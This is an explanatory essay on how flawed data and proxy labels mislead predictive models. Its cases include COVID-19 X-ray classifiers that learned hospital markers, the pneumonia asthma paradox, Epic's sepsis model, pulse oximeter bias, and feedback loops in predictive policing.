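Even if every diagnosis were correct and the test set had no duplicates, combining images from separate sources would still be a problem. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 500 X-rays, and patients with COVID-19 account for 450 of A's and 50 of B's. A classifier tells the hospitals apart by the lettering on the images, without using the lungs, and labels everyone from A "COVID-19" and everyone from B "healthy".

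| Test images | Sensitivity | Healthy patients correctly labelled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Hospital A only | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Hospital B only | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

The pooled result looks excellent, but within either hospital the classifier cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. This failure is not visible in the accuracy, which is also 90% within each hospital. If the share of COVID-19 patients at A fell to 10%, the classifier would still label everyone there "COVID-19" and would be wrong about nine patients in ten.

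The lettering is a shortcut, and training doesn't discourage a classifier from using it, because the loss is the same whether a correct answer comes from the lungs or the lettering. Many datasets from 2020 were more extreme than the example, with every positive image from one source and every negative image from another. A classifier that recognised the source would score 100% on such a dataset, and nobody could test whether it could tell positive from negative images within one source, because each source had only one kind of patient.

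Maguolo and Nanni showed that a network can easily recognise an X-ray's source, even with most of the lungs hidden. They covered the centre of each image with a black square and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was at least 0.92.

With the lungs still hidden, they then trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, and tested it with comparison images from an archive it had not seen. A fair test should give an AUC near 0.5, since the signs of disease are covered. The AUC was 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on which archive they held back. The lowest figure came when they held back the archive of images of children. These differed so much from the other comparison images that the network tended to rank them as more likely to show COVID-19 than the real COVID-19 images.

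### Finding out what the networks used

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, followed recent papers in training networks on COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and negative images from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Guessing scores an AUC of 0.5, so losing half of a perfect performance would mean falling from 1 to 0.75.

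Networks trained on the Valencia images also did much worse when tested on the first dataset, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Published images might show more obvious disease than hospital images, so the team also tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

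To find the shortcuts, the researchers first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. The method gradually changes a reference image into the image under study and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, arrows, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each source.

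Next, the researchers trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into images that resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The networks' changes showed visible differences between the two sets. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also often added or removed the side markers and altered the edges of the image. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

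A saliency map shows only an association with the output, so the researchers also edited images directly. They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. By my calculation from the reported changes, the swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

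These edits changed individual images, so they prove that the network used the markers and the patient's position, but they don't measure how much of its overall score depended on them. The drop in Valencia is better evidence of how large the problem is.

### Whether testing elsewhere is enough

Testing a classifier on data from other hospitals exposes shortcuts that exist only in the original data, such as one hospital's lettering, but it can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. Radiographers usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, but they often X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from front to back. Suppose that in every hospital 80% of COVID-19 patients and 20% of other patients are X-rayed from front to back. A classifier that detects only the direction of the beam would have an AUC of 0.80 at every hospital, but it would be no better than guessing among patients X-rayed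 in the same direction.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex on images from new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either as a shortcut there. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the performance the networks retained in Valencia came from shortcuts.

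A smaller drop on outside data is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* reports an AUC of 0.925 on an internal test set, drawn from the same source as the model's training data, and 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside sets. The model also identified 17 of 38 patients whose X-rays had been reported as normal despite a positive PCR test, while none of seven radiologists identified more than two. It may have detected signs of disease that the radiologists could not see, or it may have relied on image features unrelated to disease. The second possibility is harder to exclude because those 38 images came from the internal test set.

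As another check, the Cambridge reviewers suggest running a classifier on X-rays from before the pandemic, when nobody had COVID-19. In the invented example, the classifier would label all the old images from hospital A "COVID-19", which would expose the fault.

Better data collection would prevent much of the problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. Technical repairs such as DANN, which had helped chest X-ray classifiers stay fair at new hospitals, are a poor substitute when positive and negative images come from completely separate sources. DANN hides information from the network, and in this case hiding an image's source also hides its diagnosis.

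*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers some evidence that careful collection helps. The paper presents detectors for particular shortcuts and shows that sharpness and contrast alone could distinguish positive from negative images in COVIDx. The detectors found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those collections could still contain other shortcuts, since each detector looks for only one kind.

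### The case for starting with poor data

Early in the pandemic, PCR tests were scarce and slow, while most hospitals had X-ray machines. Wang and colleagues argued that software could help where radiologists were overloaded, and released their code and data for others to improve. They described COVID-Net as "by no means a production-ready solution". James Rudd, a senior author on the Cambridge review, acknowledged the "hunger for information" at the time and said some publications were no doubt rushed.

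This is a good defence of publishing early data and prototypes, but a weaker defence of the accuracy figures. Maguolo and Nanni describe an early study that trained on 250 positive and 250 negative X-rays its researchers had collected themselves. Its AUC of 0.80 looked poor beside the results from pooled data but was much more believable. Maguolo and Nanni's own check, published in April 2020, required only a black square and public images.

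Researchers also continued to rely on the weaker datasets. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* cites a review of more than 100 COVID-19 X-ray datasets, only nine of which met the criteria for a proper assessment of bias. None of the nine was among the most popular datasets, which more than 200 peer-reviewed articles had used. The paper describes similar faults in image collections from the later monkeypox outbreak, so the urgency of early 2020 cannot be the whole explanation.

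### Public CT collections in 2026

Reuse on this scale also happens outside emergencies. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 datasets used to train software to outline organs and tumours. The datasets list 47,049 scans, but only 23,746 are original. The other 49.5% come from earlier datasets (the abstract gives 51%). The total includes about 14,000 scans that the datasets' makers have not released, but the paper's table of datasets implies that about half of the remaining scans are also reused.

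One liver dataset in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon collection consists entirely of scans from an older dataset called LiTS. A developer who trained on one and tested on the other would be testing on the training data. Danaei and colleagues suggest a public registry of anonymous scan identifiers, which would let developers remove duplicates before dividing their data.

The researchers also rated the 22 datasets with at least 100 public scans for seven kinds of bias. The table shows how many they rated at high risk.

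| Kind of bias | What a high rating means | Datasets at high risk, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Racial | One racial group, or one hospital in a racially uniform area | 16 |
| Selection | Comparison patients lack many conditions that resemble the disease | 15 |
| Spectrum | Many important forms of the disease are missing | 12 |
| Technical | One scanner model, or only high-end research equipment | 11 |
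| Labelling | Experts did little to check the outlines | 5 |

No dataset received a high rating for its balance of age and sex or for the period it covered, though many did not document these well. Overall, the researchers placed 12 datasets in their worst category, "critical", and three in their best. The percentages in the paper's text are lower than these counts imply and appear to be based on 19 datasets. For example, the text gives 52% for racial bias, but 16 of 22 is 73%. The discussion also says that no dataset had a low risk of selection bias, but the table of ratings lists three.

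The ratings come from a new scoring system and describe what the datasets contain, not how often models trained on them fail. About three quarters of the contributions came from North America and Europe, and most of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East supplied nothing. The most common type of primary liver cancer usually develops in a scarred liver in Western patients, but in sub-Saharan Africa it often develops in younger people without scarring and looks different on a scan. A model trained on Western scans might therefore miss it.

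A dataset with a good rating can still be unsuitable for some uses. One of the three datasets with a low overall risk contains 359 scans of children from a single American centre. It may suit software for children, but a developer who used it as the healthy comparison group for adult patients would repeat the mistake developers made in 2020.

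## Pneumonia and sepsis predictors trained on hospital records

Many COVID-19 datasets were flawed because they combined images from separate sources. Records from a single hospital can also mislead a model, even when the diagnoses and outcomes are correct, because they show how patients fared after treatment and include only the tests that clinicians chose to order. These limitations affected models that predict death from pneumonia and models that predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs.

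### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They planned to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer for them. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each risk factor. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they considered the neural networks too risky to use on patients.

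*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains the decision. Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

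This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, and the records could not confirm it. Confirming it would require withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients, which would be unethical.

### Risk under usual care and risk at home

The records could show how often patients died under usual care. The project needed to know how often they would die at home. For patients with characteristics x, these are two different quantities:

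P(death | x, usual care) and P(death | x, care at home)

Suppose a share c of the patients with characteristics x go to intensive care and the rest go home. The death rate in the records is then

recorded rate = c × (death rate in intensive care) + (1 − c) × (death rate at home)

If c is 1, the last term disappears and the records contain no information about care at home. If c is slightly below 1, the few patients who went home were probably the mildest cases, so their death rate understates the risk of sending the others home. Adding more records of the same kind would not fix either problem.

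In an invented example, a region has 1,000 asthmatic patients with pneumonia each year. All of them go to intensive care, where 5% die, but 20% would die at home. Among patients without asthma, 11% die under usual care. A model trained on these records estimates a 5% risk for asthmatic patients. It passes a test on held-out records because the death rate there is also 5%. Hospitals then start sending home everyone with an estimated risk below 6%, and deaths among the asthmatic patients rise from 50 a year to 200.

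Retraining the model on the new records would raise its estimate to 20%, but only after 150 extra deaths. Hospitals would then admit asthmatic patients again, the death rate would fall to 5%, and the next model would rate them as low risk once more.

The 5% estimate is the right one for an insurer forecasting deaths under usual care. In the 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers as it stands but needs repair before it guides treatment.

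### Reading the model

The neural networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too, but nobody could find it by inspecting their weights. The team knew of several possible repairs, including removing asthma from the inputs, training without asthmatic patients, and relabelling all those patients as deaths, but none is ideal. Without asthma as an input, a network can still learn part of the pattern from related inputs such as wheezing, and relabelling treats intensive care as equivalent to death.

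The team mainly worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and die less often, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but people could see the negative weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible model that people can still read. It has the form

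log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve showing how one input, such as age or temperature, raises or lowers the risk. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. This gain of 0.014 is most of the neural networks' advantage over logistic regression on the same data, which was about 0.02.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can delete such a term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project's team had not noticed either pattern.

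A doctor can edit a term without knowing its correct value. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would raise the estimate for asthmatic patients from 5% to about 11%, still far below the 20% who would die at home. Readers are also likely to question only the patterns that surprise them. If treatment had cut the death rate of asthmatic patients from 20% to 13%, asthma would still have appeared to raise the risk, and doctors would have had little reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

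The curves also showed how missing tests affected the model's predictions. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as 0 for most patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120, a range that includes almost every healthy adult. A zero therefore partly reflected the doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital started testing everyone on arrival, that information would disappear and the model's estimates could become less accurate.

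### A sepsis score trained on doctors' decisions

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. Its early signs are often ambiguous, so many hospitals use software to watch for them. One of the most common tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software. The first version recalculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes during a patient's stay and sent an alert if the score passed a threshold.

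Epic trained this version to predict cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The label therefore depended on whether and when staff recognised the illness. If they never recognised a case, the model learned to treat that patient as not having sepsis.

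In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes alone. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, patients received timely antibiotics, so an alert might have helped in the other 183.

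Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

### How orders reveal what doctors suspect

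An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the first version did at that stage, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The study treated four orders as signs of suspicion: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) and a lactate test (a blood test that can indicate failing circulation). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

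| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing when it made predictions before doctors acted. Kamran and colleagues think that part of its accuracy came from doctors' orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the order goes into the record. Patients with such orders develop sepsis more often than others, so training can give a large weight to the orders or their results, and the score then rises because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

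Suppose doctors order a culture for 70% of the patients who go on to develop sepsis and for 10% of the others. A model whose only input was the order would have an AUC of 0.80, but doctors would learn nothing new from it. Before any cultures were ordered, every patient would have the same score and the AUC would be 0.50. The real model's inputs included antibiotics.

Besides leaked suspicion, the drop could also reflect having less information about the patient's condition early in a stay. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of that drop could therefore have occurred even if Epic's model had ignored orders.

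The scoring method may also have exaggerated the contrast. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from the period they examined, and a longer period gives a model more chances to produce a high score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. A random alert with a 1% chance of going off each hour would flag about 5% of patients in 5 hours and 58% in 86 hours, so it would appear worse than guessing. If all predictions up to discharge counted, the same alert would look useful, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours.

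*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of the first version of the sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The results probably varied partly because the researchers differed in which predictions they counted.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each health system trains on its own records. The label also changed to Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics.

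*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 of the model on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and version 1's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it depends much less on doctors having already acted.

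False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one.

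In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing clinicians its scores, so that alerts couldn't influence the orders that determine the label. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, but 68% of the 198,494 visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

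The paper's discussion section reports no significant loss of accuracy before doctors suspected sepsis, but the results are less clear. Counting only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop may have occurred because the remaining patients were sicker and harder to tell apart, rather than because of leakage. Another measure of accuracy, which tends to be higher when sepsis is more common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

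Both studies use Sepsis-3, which counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors never treated a patient for infection, a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. The studies therefore cannot show whether the model finds patients whom doctors miss altogether, as Wong and colleagues partly acknowledge.

The recorded onset may also be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 alerted a median of 3.4 hours before that onset at one balanced threshold. An alert could therefore come before the recorded onset but after clinicians would have recommended treatment. However, clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner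 when reading a case for a study than they would on a busy ward.

Evidence that either version saves lives is weak. After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published positive results for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the hospital's campaign to improve sepsis care may have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment stayed the same.

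In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still using version 1.

### Oxygen readings that look safe

Doctors' choices and measuring instruments both affect what enters a record. Pulse oximeters, which shine light through the skin to estimate the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen, vary in accuracy with skin tone. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from the same patients at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

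An oximeter error can affect both a model's inputs and its labels. Suppose two patients have a true oxygen level of 87%, but the oximeter shows 87% for one and 94% for the other. A sepsis model that uses these readings will tend to give the second patient a lower risk score. The label can also be wrong, because the Sepsis-3 definition measures organ damage partly by blood oxygen. The standard measure requires an arterial sample, but researchers often substitute the oximeter reading when there isn't one. The second patient may then have no recorded organ damage and be labeled "no sepsis".

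The reading also affects which tests doctors order. If an oximeter wrongly shows 94%, they have less reason to take the arterial sample that would reveal the error. Wong and colleagues found no sign that version 2 worked disproportionately well or badly for any racial group, but a comparison based on recorded labels cannot rule out this kind of error.

A model given patients' skin tone can learn that an oximeter reading of 94% is less reassuring in dark-skinned patients than in others, if it is trained on a label that does not depend on the oximeter, such as death. It can correct only for the average error for a given skin tone, because the oximeter may be accurate for one dark-skinned patient and badly wrong for another.

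In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for manufacturers titled *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. It recommends testing devices across the range of skin pigmentation. MedTech Dive reports that devices shown to perform comparably across skin tones should carry a prominent statement saying so. The FDA intends to review updated labels within 30 days for existing devices that meet the new criteria without modification.

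The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and even the final version will not bind manufacturers. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made completing it a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit.

The FDA recommended testing oximeters on diverse skin tones in 2013, but this voluntary guidance has had a limited effect. Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters for Skin Tone Bias* describes a study that found terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have done the tests without mentioning them in the summary. In a commentary covered by Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues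 call the new draft guidance a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended harmful effects unless the agency refines it. They note that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago. Even if oximeters improve, the old readings will remain in the archives that developers use for training.

### Using race to correct for poor records

Family history records have a similar problem. Having a close relative with colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but the medical record shows this only if the person knows about the relative's illness and someone writes it down. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson, 2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southern United States. Recorded family history predicted colorectal cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones. A model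 without race as an input underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved its predictions and placed more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any biological difference. In two equally healthy groups, 20% of people have a family history of the cancer. Their risk is 6%, and everyone else's is 2%. Group A's records are complete, but group B's contain only half of the family histories. In group A, people with no recorded history have a risk of 2%. In group B, one in nine of these people has an unrecorded history, so the average risk among them is about 2.4%. A model trained almost entirely on group A would estimate their risk at 2% and predict too few cancers in group B. A model given each person's group could learn the higher figure.

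The strongest objection is that the correction is right only on average. Of the people in group B with no recorded history, eight in nine have none, and the adjusted model overstates their risk. The rest have a history that was never recorded and a true risk of 6%, which the model still badly understates. Filling in the missing histories would fix both errors, and critics fear that adjusting for race removes the pressure to do so.

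Race is also a social category that people define differently, and the quality of records varies between clinics and over time. A correction learned in one place may be wrong in another, or become wrong as records improve. Many doctors worry that formulas that include race encourage the belief that racial differences in health are innate. That concern contributed to the move away from using race in kidney function estimates and other medical formulas.

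Whether including race as an input helps a model also depends on the label. Adding race to the cost score could have made the bias worse. Recorded cancers can also be a biased label. If Black patients get fewer colonoscopies, fewer of their cancers may be recorded, and a model given their race could learn to underestimate their risk.

Developers could instead use an input that describes the flaw in the data directly, such as whether a patient knows their relatives' medical history. A model could then distinguish "no family history" from "unknown" for every patient, including white patients who know little about their relatives.

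## Crime forecasts trained on arrest records

Police records depend on where officers go and whom they stop, just as hospital records depend on which tests doctors order. Software trained on police records is mainly used to forecast where crime will happen, so that commanders can send patrols there, and to score individuals by how likely they are to offend again. Judges may consult these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Both kinds of software use recorded incidents or arrests as a proxy label for crime.

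### Crimes, reports and arrests

Nobody has a full list of the crimes committed in a city. The police learn of some from victims or witnesses and come across others themselves, and only some of the crimes they know about lead to an arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures for 2015 in which American police forces cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, usually by arresting someone.

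Patrols affect the number of arrests more than the number of crimes the public reports. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, but drug possession has no victim to report it, so it usually enters the records only when an officer finds the drugs. If people in two districts carry drugs equally often but officers search five times as many people in one, the records will show about five times as many offences there.

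Victims' reports are also distorted, because people who distrust the police are less likely to call them. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac note that the balance between the effects of patrols and of residents' reporting is unknown and probably varies with the type of crime.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac measured the distortion for drug crime in Oakland, California, by comparing the police department's 2010 drug arrests with an estimate of how many drug users lived in each part of the city. For the estimate, they combined a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics with a national health survey that asks about drug use. Arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and mostly followed population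 density.

The researchers then fed the police records into a forecasting method that the company PredPol had published. The method treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the chance of aftershocks nearby. It estimates the rate of crime in each square of a map on day t as

rate(t) = μ + the sum of θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over all past incidents i

Here μ is the square's background rate, tᵢ is the date of a recorded incident, θ sets how much each incident raises the rate, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The formula contains nothing about who lives in the square, and PredPol argued that leaving out race protected civil rights. Lum and Isaac recorded which squares in Oakland the method would have selected for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Selecting squares by location alone would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although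 estimated drug use was roughly equal.

This study simulated what the method would do with drug records. The Markup (2021) points out that it did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent studies are rare because companies do not release their raw data. The survey estimate is also uncertain for individual neighbourhoods. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary of the work, states the assumption that drug users commit drug crimes where they live. Drug dealing could be more concentrated than drug use. These uncertainties weaken the main finding less than they might, because they would have to account for a 200-fold difference in arrests.

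### Patrols that create their own evidence

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if extra patrols found 20% more crime wherever the method sent them, and the new incidents went back into the data. The predicted rates in targeted areas rose even further above those elsewhere. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyzed this feedback loop with a simple mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Each day an officer goes to one of two districts, with a probability equal to that district's share of the recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to that district's record, while the other district's record stays the same because no officer was there to find crime.

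Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A starts with 60 records and B with 40. Each week the police divide 100 patrols between the districts in proportion to their total records so far, and half of the patrols in each district find an incident. In the first week, 60 patrols in A find 30 incidents and 40 patrols in B find 20. The totals are now 90 and 60, so A again gets 60% of the patrols. After ten weeks the totals are 360 and 240. The gap has grown from 20 records to 120 only because the police sent more patrols to A, though it could look like mounting evidence that A has more crime.

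Here the loop preserves the original imbalance on average, but chance can shift A's share of patrols when there are few records. Ensign and colleagues show that when A and B have equal crime, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. If A starts with three records and B with two, A's share averages 60%, but B has a 31% chance of ending up with more patrols, and A's share has only a 15% chance of ending between 45% and 55%.

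If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the loop enlarges the gap. When patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, but this can take a very long time. If both districts start with 100 records, the second would typically have twice as many as the first only after they had accumulated about 300,000 in total. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the forecast discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

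Ensign and colleagues ran the model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland figures. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen district had 7, but their estimated daily drug-use incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36. Assigning officers in proportion to those estimates would have put 61% of them in the first district. The model used only incidents that officers discovered, and it dropped 1% of its records each round. It converged on sending all officers to the first district.

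### Discounting what patrols find

The proposed correction discards a larger share of the incidents from places where patrols were more likely to be. With two districts, the police keep each incident from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and each incident from B with a probability equal to A's share. In the first week of the example, they keep 40% of the 30 incidents from A and 60% of the 20 from B, which is 12 from each. Districts with equal crime now add equal numbers of records, so the original imbalance fades.

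| After week | Records, A and B, no correction | A's share of patrols | Records, A and B, with correction | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 90 and 60 | 60% | 72 and 52 | 58% |
| 2 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 84 and 64 | 57% |
| 3 | 150 and 100 | 60% | 96 and 76 | 56% |
| 10 | 360 and 240 | 60% | 183 and 163 | 53% |

Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Because the correction changes only the data, a police force could apply it without access to the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published method in 300 simulated one-year runs. The split of patrols varied wildly from run to run without the correction, while the corrected split still fluctuated, but around the right value.

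The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. If officers in A searched people twice as readily as officers in B, the corrected records would show twice as much crime in A, and A would end up with two thirds of the patrols. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district should have fewer incidents over time, which would counteract the feedback loop.

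### Forecasts based on victims' reports

Most place-based systems forecast crimes such as burglary and car theft, which the police mainly learn about from victims, and do not use drug arrests. Victims report crimes in both districts regardless of where the patrols are, which weakens the feedback loop. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight and both match true crime rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive sends 66% of Oakland patrols to the busiest district. The correct share is 61%, so the error is much smaller than if all patrols went there.

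A field trial in Los Angeles gives the best available evidence on forecasts of this kind. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the forecasting method. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, where they were to spend their spare patrol time. The map came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random each day, and the officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

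The racial make-up of arrests hardly differed between the analyst's days and the algorithm's. In Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 66% of arrests on the analyst's days and 67% on the algorithm's. Across the three divisions, the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.70).

These totals are a poor guide to what happened inside the boxes, where police made only about 6% of the arrests on the algorithm's days. After an adjustment for unequal numbers of days, arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 to 326, when the algorithm chose the boxes. Arrests of Black people there rose from 82 to 182. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the overall increase to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. The number of arrests per reported crime did not rise significantly in any division and fell in one.

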